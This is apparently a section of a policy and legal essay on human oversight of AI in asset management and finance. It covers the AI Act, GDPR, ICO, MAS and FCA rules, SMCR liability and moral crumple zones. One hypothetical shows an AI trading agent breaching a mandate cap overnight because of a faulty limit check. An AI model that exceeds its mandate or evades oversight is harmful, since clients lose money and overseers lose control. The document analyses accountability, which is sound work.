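Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that cases like this reflect a problem with the rules themselves. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In his view, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software or deciding not to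 use it. The reviewer may also end up taking the blame.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply is that people sometimes improve on algorithms. The merchants raised profit, and the lenders made better decisions about firms on which the model had little information. These results weaken the claim that people can't oversee software, but they don't refute Green's argument about legitimacy. He criticises policies that assume discretion helps, whereas the companies in those experiments tested whether it did.

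Another reply is that oversight can work if organisations create the right conditions. The EDPS report takes four from Sterz and colleagues (2024):

- the operator has a way to intervene;
- the operator has the information needed to judge the system's decisions;
- the operator has real authority to override them;
- the operator's intentions fit the purpose of the oversight.

The Polish staff clearly lacked the third. The European professionals who put their company's interests ahead of fairness fell short on the fourth, which is harder to fix because their employer may have wanted them to put its interests first.

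Laux (2023) argues that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers can be biased or mistaken. He proposes rotating overseers, making decisions collectively and publishing tests of how well oversight works. Rotation could help a pension scheme whose risk officer has become too close to the trading desk, but it would help less if every risk officer expected a bonus for approving trades, because the replacement would have the same incentive.

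The EDPS largely agrees with Green on legitimacy. It warns that relying on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and recommends public evaluation and approval before use. But it keeps human oversight as one of several protections, which seems right for asset management too. A water company should test its ranking program as though nobody would check the results. If the program fails, a planner's power to reject its rankings is a poor reason to buy it. If it passes, the planner can still catch occasional exceptions, such as a main that the council is about to dig up.

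### What makes an override useful

In these studies, people helped most when they had information the model lacked. The council's plan to dig up the road is a good reason to override the ranking, but a feeling that the main "looks old" probably isn't, since the model already includes its age. The recorded reason for an override should therefore state which fact the model lacked.

Feedback lets people learn which of their hunches are reliable. Merchants find out within weeks or months whether a part sold, but a planner who postpones replacing 20 mains a year, each with a 2% chance of bursting, will see a burst among them only about once every two and a half years. When the planner does replace a main, nobody learns whether the replacement was necessary. Practice on old cases with known outcomes can partly make up for slow feedback. The EDPS reports that exposing people to system failures during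 training reduces automation bias.

Feedback can also keep reviewers alert when errors are rare. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images and tell screeners immediately whether they spotted them. A surveying firm could plant a few wrong valuations among those awaiting review. If the surveyor catches three of ten, the firm has a rough estimate of *h* in the formula above. The firm must make sure the planted errors never reach a client.

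People also need time to form their own view. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the system's answer, at least when the task isn't urgent. An engineer who has already picked the ten worst mains will notice when the program leaves one out. Making a judgement first takes longer than approving a finished list, and the company has to budget for the extra time.

Authority includes freedom from punishment both for a reasonable override that turns out badly and for following the program. A manager who is blamed only for losses that follow an override is safest never overriding, as the Polish staff seem to have concluded.

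### Correcting an estimate or asserting a value

All these tests score overrides against an outcome, such as profit, repayment or forecast accuracy, so they suit overrides that correct an estimate. They can't score an override based on a person's values in the same way, because that person disagrees with the program's objective.

The same override can be either kind. In the earlier example, main A scored 20 and main B scored 10 (0.02 × 500), because main B had a 2% chance of bursting and its hospital counted for 500 homes. A planner who puts main B first may think its chance of bursting is above 4% (0.04 × 500 = 20) or that the hospital should count for more than 1,000 homes (0.02 × 1,000 = 20). Burst records can eventually test the first belief but not the second.

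Whether the competing lenders' overrides improved decisions also depends on the measure. The overrides made decisions worse on credit risk, which the model was built to predict, but may have made them better on sales. Judging whether the lenders used their discretion well therefore requires deciding how much extra risk a sale is worth. Kesavan and colleagues likewise found that a more accurate forecast need not mean more profit, even though both measures concern the same stock.

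A reviewer can still check a value override by asking instead whether the person had authority to depart from the approved weight and whether they would treat a hospital in another district the same way. If several planners make overrides that imply a hospital is worth more than 1,000 homes, the reviewer should take that figure to the board. The board can then raise the approved weight or tell the planners to stop. Until the board decides, a family on main A may wait longer for a new pipe because of a value that only the planners have chosen.

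## How laws and guidance word the duty to keep human control

A board can tell its planners to stop overriding a ranking only if everyone involved knows that the board has that power. General laws on AI and personal data, and guidance for financial firms, have to settle who holds such powers across many kinds of organisation. They differ in whom the organisation must identify, which power that person keeps, what evidence the organisation must hold, and whether they are binding.

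The wording of the duty affects what a water company must do about AI that runs its pumps. If a rule only requires human oversight, having someone watch a screen may be enough. A more specific rule could require the company to record which engineer on each shift may switch the AI off. It could also require an annual test to check that the switch works. If these requirements appear only in voluntary guidance, the company could ignore them.

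In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein objects to treating human oversight as a single idea. He divides the legal rules by whether they require a person as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". This division helps explain why the EU's two main laws look so different, since the AI Act mostly concerns people who operate a system, while data protection law concerns people who decide an individual's case.

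### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and splits the duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If an Irish water company buys and uses a high-risk system that monitors pressure in its mains and closes valves when a main bursts, the company is the deployer and the system's developer is the provider.

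Article 14 is mostly a design rule for the provider, which must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. How much the system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the software or tell the company which ones to set up. Either way, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

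- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires these abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so a provider could argue that its system doesn't need a stop button. A button is also little use if company policy lets only the operations director press it and the director can't be reached.

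Article 26 requires the company to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The company doesn't have to publish their names, report them to a regulator or obtain their signatures. It is free to organise its own staff, so it can give the task to whichever engineers are on shift. "Support" could include enough time to do the job, but Article 26 doesn't limit how many systems or alarms one person may handle.

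The company must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This duty falls on the company, so an engineer who stops the system relies on the employer's authority, not on a personal right under the Act.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If a similar rule applied to valves, a street could flood while the company looked for a second engineer.

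Both articles are binding, and a large company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the EU has postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for a list of uses that includes critical infrastructure and credit assessment, as The National Law Review (2026) reports. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

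If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they generally do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. A company that buys a system before then should therefore check whether each later update makes Article 26 apply.

### Why a pressure monitor is high-risk and a portfolio is not

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The main entry for physical assets covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to work, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

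Software that ranks mains for replacement is probably not a safety component, because it helps plan a budget and doesn't directly protect any main. Yet its mistakes could do more harm than a faulty pressure monitor. If it wrongly ranks a hospital's main last for ten years, the company may learn of the error only when the main bursts.

AI that sets pump speeds to save electricity is harder to classify. It runs the network rather than protecting it, but the company shouldn't assume it falls outside the list if a bad setting could endanger people. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

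A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk duties if the AI does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless the AI profiles individuals. The provider, which may want to avoid these duties, makes and documents the initial assessment itself.

In finance, Annex III covers AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, except AI used to detect fraud, and AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. If a fund lends to consumers and uses AI to score their credit, that AI would be high-risk. The pension scheme's rebalancing program would not be high-risk even if it managed £100 billion. If it only applies the trustees' 63% threshold, it is probably not AI under the Act, because the definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

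The list reflects the Act's concern with health, safety and fundamental rights. Refusing a loan can deny one person a home, whereas a bad trade spreads a loss across a whole scheme. That loss can still be large. If a £100 million scheme loses 2%, its members or the employer lose £2 million. A better defence of the list is that investment firms must already follow rules on approving and stopping algorithms, although those rules mainly protect the market rather than the client.

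### Decisions about an individual

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about individuals that are made solely by automated means and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

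The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most of these decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, such as telling the person about the decision and offering human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

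The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on what "meaningful human involvement" requires between 31 March and 29 May 2026. CFI.co's *SPP AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes four conditions in the draft guidance. The reviewer must:

- have training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- have the authority and information to reach a different conclusion;
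- review the decision while it can still change;
- review every decision, because spot checks leave the rest unchecked.

The last condition is stricter than the RICS standard, which accepts dip samples for high-volume work. Suppose a pension administrator's software calculates 2,000 members' benefits a month. At six minutes each, checking them all would take 200 hours, while checking one in ten would take 20. If the administrator checks one in ten, the other 1,800 calculations would count as solely automated under the draft. UK law could still permit them, but those members would be entitled to the safeguards.

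EU rules on automated decisions can still apply when a person takes the final step. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. A property manager who almost always follows a program's scores for prospective tenants may therefore be making automated decisions, even if a person signs every decision letter.

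Many asset management decisions concern a fund or a pipe rather than an individual. The examples below assume that no person meaningfully reviews the result.

| What the software does | Do the rules on automated decisions apply? |
|---|---|
| Suspends a member's pension on suspicion of fraud | Yes |
| Sells £4.8 million of shares for the whole scheme | No, because it decides nothing about a particular member |
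| Chooses how to invest one saver's pension pot from their age and answers to a questionnaire | Probably, depending on how much the choice affects the saver |
| Rejects an applicant for a flat that a property fund owns | Probably, because it can deny someone a home |
| Ranks mains by age, material and past bursts | No, because it decides about pipes |
| Chooses which households get bottled water first, using their medical details | Probably, with the UK's stricter conditions for health data |

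CFI.co points out that an agent starting a rebalancing falls outside the ICO's test, although this work used to require an accountable person. Members could lose far more from a mistaken £4.8 million sale than from an error in one benefit calculation, but these rules wouldn't let them demand that a person review the sale.

### Guidance for financial firms

Financial regulators' guidance can cover that sale, because it applies to the firm's use of AI even if no individual is directly affected. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

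MAS also comes closer than the AI Act to requiring institutions to name the people accountable for their AI. *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that each institution should keep an inventory of its AI that includes approved uses, training data and "the humans accountable". Each institution should also assess how much harm poor performance could do and how much autonomy the AI has, so a program that sells shares by itself should face tighter controls than one that only recommends a sale. Basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails.

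The duties fall due in two stages, on 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), although The Straits Times puts the second date a day later. Institutions need the inventory by the first date, and must be able to test and monitor their AI and keep it under strict human control by the second. In the year between, a firm could list a manager as accountable for a program without having to show that the manager can control it.

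Institutions also remain accountable for AI from outside suppliers. If they can't reduce a supplier's risks to an acceptable level, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. Breaching MAS guidelines is not in itself an offence, but it can affect how MAS judges an institution's overall risk. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

A November 2024 circular from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) treats the use of AI language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. For these uses, a person should check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. Senior management must ensure that suitably qualified staff oversee the model.

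A firm can easily record whether someone made this check, but a reviewer could confirm every fact about a fund and still pass a recommendation that is too risky for the client. The firm therefore also needs its usual suitability assessment. The circular doesn't cover a numerical optimiser without a language model, even if it has far more influence over the portfolio.

In the United States, FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns brokers that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to track what agents do. The report creates no new legal requirements, so brokers' binding duties still come from existing rules, such as the market access rule.

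ESMA's May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services holds a firm's management body responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement interprets binding EU investment law but isn't binding itself. It doesn't specify whether a dealer who sees a program malfunction should stop the program or call a director first.

IOSCO's March 2025 consultation report on AI in capital markets describes how firms use AI, what the risks are and what safeguards some firms have, but does not recommend rules. A firm writing its own policy would find more wording to use in IOSCO's 2021 guidance on signing off AI systems.

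### Voluntary frameworks

Trustees of British pension schemes have guidance from both a regulator and a trade body. The Pensions Regulator's *AI plan*, as quoted by CFI.co, states that trustees "remain accountable for decisions and outcomes" even when they delegate. IPE, a pensions publication, reports that the regulator wants AI to support human decisions, not replace them. On that view, a program that chooses its own threshold for selling shares would be hard to defend.

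The Society of Pension Professionals (SPP), whose members run, advise and invest for pension schemes, published *Governance in the Age of AI* on 29 July 2026. The paper's five principles include "meaningful human oversight", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The SPP warns trustees not to accept nominal oversight and refers them to the ICO's draft conditions. Trustees could apply those conditions to a rebalancing program, though data law doesn't require it. For example, they could ask whether the reviewer can refuse a trade and whether the review happens before the order goes out.

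Under the framework, contracts should also require suppliers to disclose which AI they use, what data it handles and which outputs a person reviews. These terms would give trustees useful evidence before they hire a supplier. The SPP has no power to enforce the framework. Jo Fellowes, who chairs its administration committee, told CFI.co that trustees and the industry had not yet challenged administrators and advisers enough to know whether their practices would meet the ICO's draft conditions.

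Members may not find out either. The framework calls for registers, audit trails and validation records, but Fellowes expects these to stay private to trustees, partly to protect members' data and commercial confidentiality. The SPP would support telling members how AI influences financial decisions. That would reveal less than the records but be much easier for members to use.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard for organisations in any industry. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to control its AI. Top management must assign responsibilities, and the standard's guidance suggests using human reviewers with authority to override the AI. An organisation can leave out some of the listed controls with justification. A certificate alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone can stop a particular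 program, and a customer would need to ask which systems and controls it covers.

### The wording side by side

In the table, quotation marks show original wording and the other phrases are paraphrases.

| Instrument | Central phrase | Person identified | Power that person keeps | Evidence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | Nobody in particular | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | The provider's design and instructions | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses |
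| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training and authority | People the deployer chooses | Whatever authority the deployer gives them | Logs for at least six months | The same |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions | Nobody in particular | Reconsider a decision when the individual asks | Proof that the organisation complied | Yes |
| UK rules, with the ICO's draft | "meaningful human involvement" | A trained reviewer | Reach a different conclusion in time | Proof that the review met the conditions | The law is; the guidance is a draft |
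| MAS guidelines | "remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver" | Accountable people in the inventory | Control in general terms, by October 2028 | Inventory, risk assessments and tests | No, but MAS supervises firms against them |
| SFC circular | A person checks the facts first | Senior management and a reviewer | Correct the output before the client sees it | Records of testing and review | No, but the SFC expects firms to follow it |
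| FINRA's 2026 report | Consider a person in the loop | Nobody in particular | The firm decides | Tracking of agents' actions | No |
| ESMA's 2024 statement | Responsible whoever or whatever decides | The management body | Not specified | Records that existing law requires | No, but it interprets binding law |
| SPP framework | "meaningful human oversight" | Trustees and suppliers' reviewers | Challenge and change the output | Registers, audit trails and contract terms | No |
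| ISO/IEC 42001 | Roles and responsibilities for AI | People top management chooses | Override, in its guidance | Documents and audits | No, unless a contract requires it |

### What the wording leaves open

A requirement for human oversight that doesn't assign the task to anyone can fail even in a well-staffed control room. If three engineers share a screen and the company hasn't decided who is responsible for the alarms, each may reasonably assume that a colleague is handling an alarm. Even if nobody responded, the company could truthfully report that people were overseeing the system throughout.

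Naming an accountable person doesn't ensure human control if that person can't stop the system. Suppose an asset manager's inventory correctly lists its head of dealing as accountable for a rebalancing program that runs on a supplier's computers. Only the supplier can pause the program, and the supplier's helpdesk opens at 9 a.m., an hour after the London market. If the program starts selling £100,000 of shares a minute by mistake when the market opens, it will have sold £6 million before anyone at the helpdesk can answer.

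CFI.co proposes treating an agent like the person whose work it has taken over. The agent would have a defined mandate, a named owner, a record of what it did and why, and someone with the authority to stop it. This covers most of what the general rules omit, but an agent may replace several people who used to check one another. If it takes over from both the portfolio manager who proposed trades and the risk officer who challenged them, giving it one owner would remove that check. The firm would need to keep the risk officer's power to refuse trades separate from the owner's job.

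General wording is practical because it can apply to different kinds of organisation. A rule that names the duty engineer would suit a water company but not a four-person investment firm. The Business Times reports that respondents to the MAS consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach, but firms have their own reasons to prefer flexible rules. Goldenfein argues that organisations use human oversight requirements to balance compliance and efficiency and to distribute liability. If so, an organisation that can choose the overseer may pick someone who can take the blame but has little influence over the system.

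Instead of writing a different rule for every industry, regulators can require each organisation to fill in the details itself, as MAS does for accountable people. They can extend that requirement to cover who has the power to stop an automated system and what evidence shows that stopping it works. An asset manager might then record that the dealing manager on each day's rota can stop the rebalancing program without anyone's consent, and that the firm tests this every quarter with the supplier's helpdesk closed.

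## What the named person is answerable for

The person a firm has named as able to stop its rebalancing program may be asleep when the program goes wrong. Somebody then has to decide who compensates the client and whether anyone at the firm deserves a penalty. In UK finance, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) covers penalties for individuals. Compensation depends mostly on the contract, so a client may be owed compensation even when no individual is penalized, and vice versa.

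### How the regime attaches liability

The people who run a regulated firm hold senior management functions, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person is responsible for managing. After a failure, the regulator can use these statements to work out which senior managers to investigate.

The main source of liability is the duty of responsibility in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It lets the FCA act against someone if it can show four things:

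- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was one of its senior managers at the time;
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened;
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The last item is the reasonable-steps test. Parliament planned to make senior managers of banks prove they had passed it, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulator. A manager with no records is still in a weak position, because the regulator can ask why nobody wrote down a step that supposedly took place.

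Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. One, quoted in Vixio's *Regulatory Impact Summary*, requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that the part of the business they are responsible for complies with regulation. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 under these rules over a failed move to a new IT system. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready and had not challenged that assurance enough.

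A penalty can be a fine, a public censure, or a restriction or ban on working in the industry. FCA rules forbid firms from paying an employee's fine.

The officer who authorised the pension scheme's rebalancing program is usually not a senior manager, so the duty of responsibility doesn't apply to them. But the officer must follow the conduct rules for ordinary staff, which require integrity and due skill, care and diligence. If the officer approved the program without reading the test results, the regulator could ask them to explain this and ask the senior manager why nobody noticed.

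### A mandate broken overnight

Suppose the pension scheme's contract with its manager, the mandate, caps shares at 63% of the £100 million. The firm uses an AI agent that can trade at night in index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The mandate counts futures as shares, but the agent's limit check leaves them out. At 2 a.m. the agent buys enough futures to raise the scheme's exposure to shares to 70%, which is £7 million over the cap. Share prices fall 4% before a dealer arrives at 7 a.m. and sells, so the excess costs the scheme £280,000.

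Several senior managers could be answerable. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regulators have decided against a separate senior role for AI, so in many firms attention falls on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology, and the chief risk function. The law firm doubts that the head of a business area could escape responsibility by blaming either of them. In this case, the senior manager for investment might have to explain why the agent could trade futures at all, and the chief risk officer might have to explain why the check did not cover futures.

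The FCA would first have to show that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, and a breach of the mandate doesn't automatically prove that. If the firm had sound controls and one unusual trade got past them, the scheme may have a contract claim even though the FCA has no case. In this example the check had a basic gap, which looks much more like a breach of the FCA's general requirement for adequate risk management.

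The argument would then turn to what the senior manager did beforehand.

| Subject | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The manager asked which instruments the tests covered | The test report listed futures as untested and the manager approved the launch anyway |
| Limits | A separate system was supposed to block any order over the cap, and the manager had seen it work | The agent checked its own orders and nothing else did |
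| Earlier warnings | After a near miss in March, the manager had the cause fixed | The March report reached the manager, who took no action |
| Night cover | A named dealer was on call with the power to stop the agent | Alerts went to an inbox that nobody read until morning |
| Delegation | A competent head of trading had written duties and reported monthly | The manager assumed that the IT department was handling it |
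| Response | The firm stopped the agent, told the trustees that morning and checked its other clients | Staff spent a week deciding whether to tell the trustees |
| Records | Minutes written before the launch | A memo written after the loss to explain the launch |

Having read every test report would do little to help a manager who ignored the March warning, because the warning concerned the failure that happened. Under its enforcement guidance, the FCA considers what a competent senior manager would have done at the time. If the futures market had changed its contract codes at midnight and every reasonable test had passed the day before, the manager would have a good defence even though the scheme lost the same £280,000.

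### What is reasonable when software decides

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests, based on past enforcement over IT projects, that senior managers should consider what a tool is for, understand what it depends on, look at how staff tested it, approve it carefully and monitor how it performs. The firm thinks this list is incomplete for AI that replaces human decisions, because the FCA's guidance on its conduct rules stresses "personal culpability", and it is unclear how culpable a person is for a program's unreasonable behaviour.

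Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a senior manager who approves a tool for handling customers' cases after good test results, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the outcome is the same as before, but in 5% the tool fails badly and seriously harms customers. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but concedes that the point is arguable under the current regime.

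The 95% figure can't settle what the manager is answerable for, because 500 of the 10,000 customers still suffer serious harm and the manager had advice before the launch that some failures were likely. A regulator would want to know whether the manager asked which customers were most at risk and whether the firm could have sent their cases to a person. If the firm could not identify those customers beforehand, the manager still had to decide whether faster service for most people justified harm to some. Because that is a value choice, a record of who approved it would matter more than another accuracy test.

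According to Addleshaw Goddard, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in a 20 January 2026 report that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage AI risks, and it had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque tools. The committee called on the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on the level of assurance the regulators expect from senior managers when AI causes harm.

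TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that Mills's July 2026 review found the senior managers regime robust while people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or take its advice. The regime comes under pressure when people only approve what AI has prepared or watch it act. By then the AI's workings may be opaque, and its behaviour may have changed since it was last tested. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) adds that, in Mills's analysis, accountability at the observer stage, where people only watch, is probably still clear on paper but harder to exercise. Meaningful human control is also hard to prove, which makes it hard for senior managers to show they took reasonable steps.

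Mills found that no firm wanted to change the accountability model, although many were considering how to comply with it as automation increases. He agreed that the model still applies, and the overnight breach suggests how it can. Nobody controlled the purchase at 2 a.m., so there is no point looking for a reasonable step at that hour, but the senior manager had months to test the limit check and arrange night cover. This reasoning is less helpful if the agent has changed since its tests, because the manager would then need evidence of regular retesting as well as a careful launch.

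The guidance the committee wanted has partly appeared. The FCA promised in March 2026 to share examples of good and poor practice, and it published them on 19 October without creating new rules. In *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer counts 20 short case studies and quotes the FCA's description of its good-practice examples as "illustrative, non-exhaustive".

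According to the summary in National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, with expert help where needed. That wording mostly repeats the legal test, and a manager can't tell from it whether a 5% failure rate is tolerable or how much testing is enough.

The FCA's criticisms are more useful. It found that some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems, and arrangements added later left gaps in accountability. A firm that launched the futures agent before organising night cover would fit that description. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that an FCA official, in a speech on the same day, also wanted firms to include significant AI near misses in their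 incident reporting. If firms do this, a senior manager will find it harder to overlook a near miss like the one in March or explain it away later.

Ropes & Gray expects firms' boards and lawyers to treat this kind of non-binding guidance as a reference point, so a senior manager who departs from it should record why.

### The 2026 reforms

The government is cutting the regime's paperwork while AI makes accountability harder to trace. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the government's and regulators' shared aim of halving the administrative burden. It proposes removing certification and the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from the Financial Services and Markets Act, so that regulators could set their own rules on both. Regulators could also let firms notify them of some senior manager appointments instead of waiting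 for approval.

Firms must currently certify every year that staff such as the officer who authorises algorithms are fit for their jobs. Several respondents told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. A small minority said that certification supports a culture of individual accountability below senior level, and some feared that standards would vary without it, especially in smaller firms. Both views may be right, because an annual certificate can be useless at a careful firm and still make a careless one check whether its algorithm approver is competent.

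The regulators published their plans on 22 October 2026, before Parliament had passed the necessary law. The FCA would abolish certification without a replacement and rely on existing rules that require competent staff. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) puts the saving at £133 million a year, more than half of the total the FCA expects. Firms would check staff's honesty and competence on appointment and whenever they had a reason to, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026).

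Abolishing the certificate would remove the annual check and the officer's entry in the public register. The officer would still be liable for a careless approval, because the conduct rules would continue to apply. Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) notes that the FCA has asked whether to keep some certification functions. Algorithmic trading is a reasonable candidate to keep, since a single bad approval there can affect every client at once.

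Senior managers, including those whom firms appoint by notification, would still have the duty of responsibility and a statement of responsibilities. Firms would hold revised statements internally instead of sending them to the regulators, so a regulator investigating the overnight breach would have to ask the firm for the latest version, and would want to know when the firm last edited it.

The FCA also proposes to abolish the "other overall responsibility" function, which firms use for people who run a business area without holding another senior function. This could move responsibility further from the software. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that firms would have to give the function's responsibilities to other senior managers, who could rely more on delegation and reporting to show that they were in control. If the head of quantitative investment holds the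 function now, a chief executive who has never seen the agent's test results may become answerable instead.

The FCA would also raise the threshold at which asset managers become "enhanced" firms, which face stricter rules, from £65 billion of assets to £100 billion. Enhanced firms need a senior manager with overall responsibility for each area of the business, and their chief of operations, if they have one, must be a senior manager. A firm with £80 billion would no longer have to meet those requirements. It could still name a senior manager for its AI, and its trustees could ask it to.

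None of this is law yet. The bill reached the Commons from the Lords in September and was still in committee on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). Even after it passes, most provisions will start only when the Treasury sets a date, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*. The regulators' consultations close on 22 January 2027. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027 and bring them in about six months later. Until then, firms must keep certifying the officer.

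### What Tyndaris shows about contracts

A client who loses money through a trading program usually sues the firm, and the SMCR plays little part. The best-known English example is *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM*. Bloomberg's *Who to Sue When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* (2019) recounts how the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan agreed to let a system called K1 manage $2.5 billion, most of it borrowed. K1 gauged investors' mood from news and social media, predicted the price of American stock futures and sent orders to a broker. It started trading in late 2017 and lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018.

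Li's company, MMWWVWM, stopped using K1. The investment manager, Tyndaris, sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and MMWWVWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never guaranteed a profit. The parties reportedly settled before trial, so the case set no precedent on who bears the loss when AI trades badly.

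In its contract dispute with Tyndaris, MMWWVWM had to prove that Tyndaris had made false statements about K1 before the deal, and that MMWWVWM had relied on them and lost money as a result. It did not have to prove that any particular manager at Tyndaris had failed to take reasonable steps. A losing trade would not have been enough by itself, since K1 could have worked exactly as Tyndaris described and still lost money.

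In the overnight example, the pension scheme's claim is simpler because the mandate sets a numerical cap. If the mandate makes that cap strict, the firm owes compensation for exceeding it even if every senior manager took every reasonable step. If shares had risen 4% instead, the scheme would have gained £280,000 and had no loss to claim, but the FCA could still act over the missing check. Any fine would go to public funds, not to the scheme's members.

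### The moral crumple zone

Personal liability can also fall on someone who could have done little to prevent the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

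One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them, though the designers had chosen what the light measured.

A dealer who has to release 400 AI-generated orders an hour has nine seconds for each one, which isn't enough time to calculate the scheme's total exposure to shares. If a faulty limit check lets through a trade that takes the scheme over its limit, and the firm's investigation concludes only that "the dealer approved the trade", that conclusion will be accurate but the faulty check will stay in place.

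Defenders of personal liability reply that it gives managers a reason to refuse unsafe systems. A large firm can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but a manager facing a ban can't. According to Simmons & Simmons, Mills similarly regards the regime as an important check on firms that would pursue "growth at all costs" and factor sanctions into their plans.

Whether liability has this effect depends on what the person can change. Let *F* be the personal cost of a penalty, *p* the chance of a breach and *q* the chance of a penalty if a breach occurs. Someone who insists on another test before launch gains, on average,

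F × (p₀q₀ − p₁q₁)

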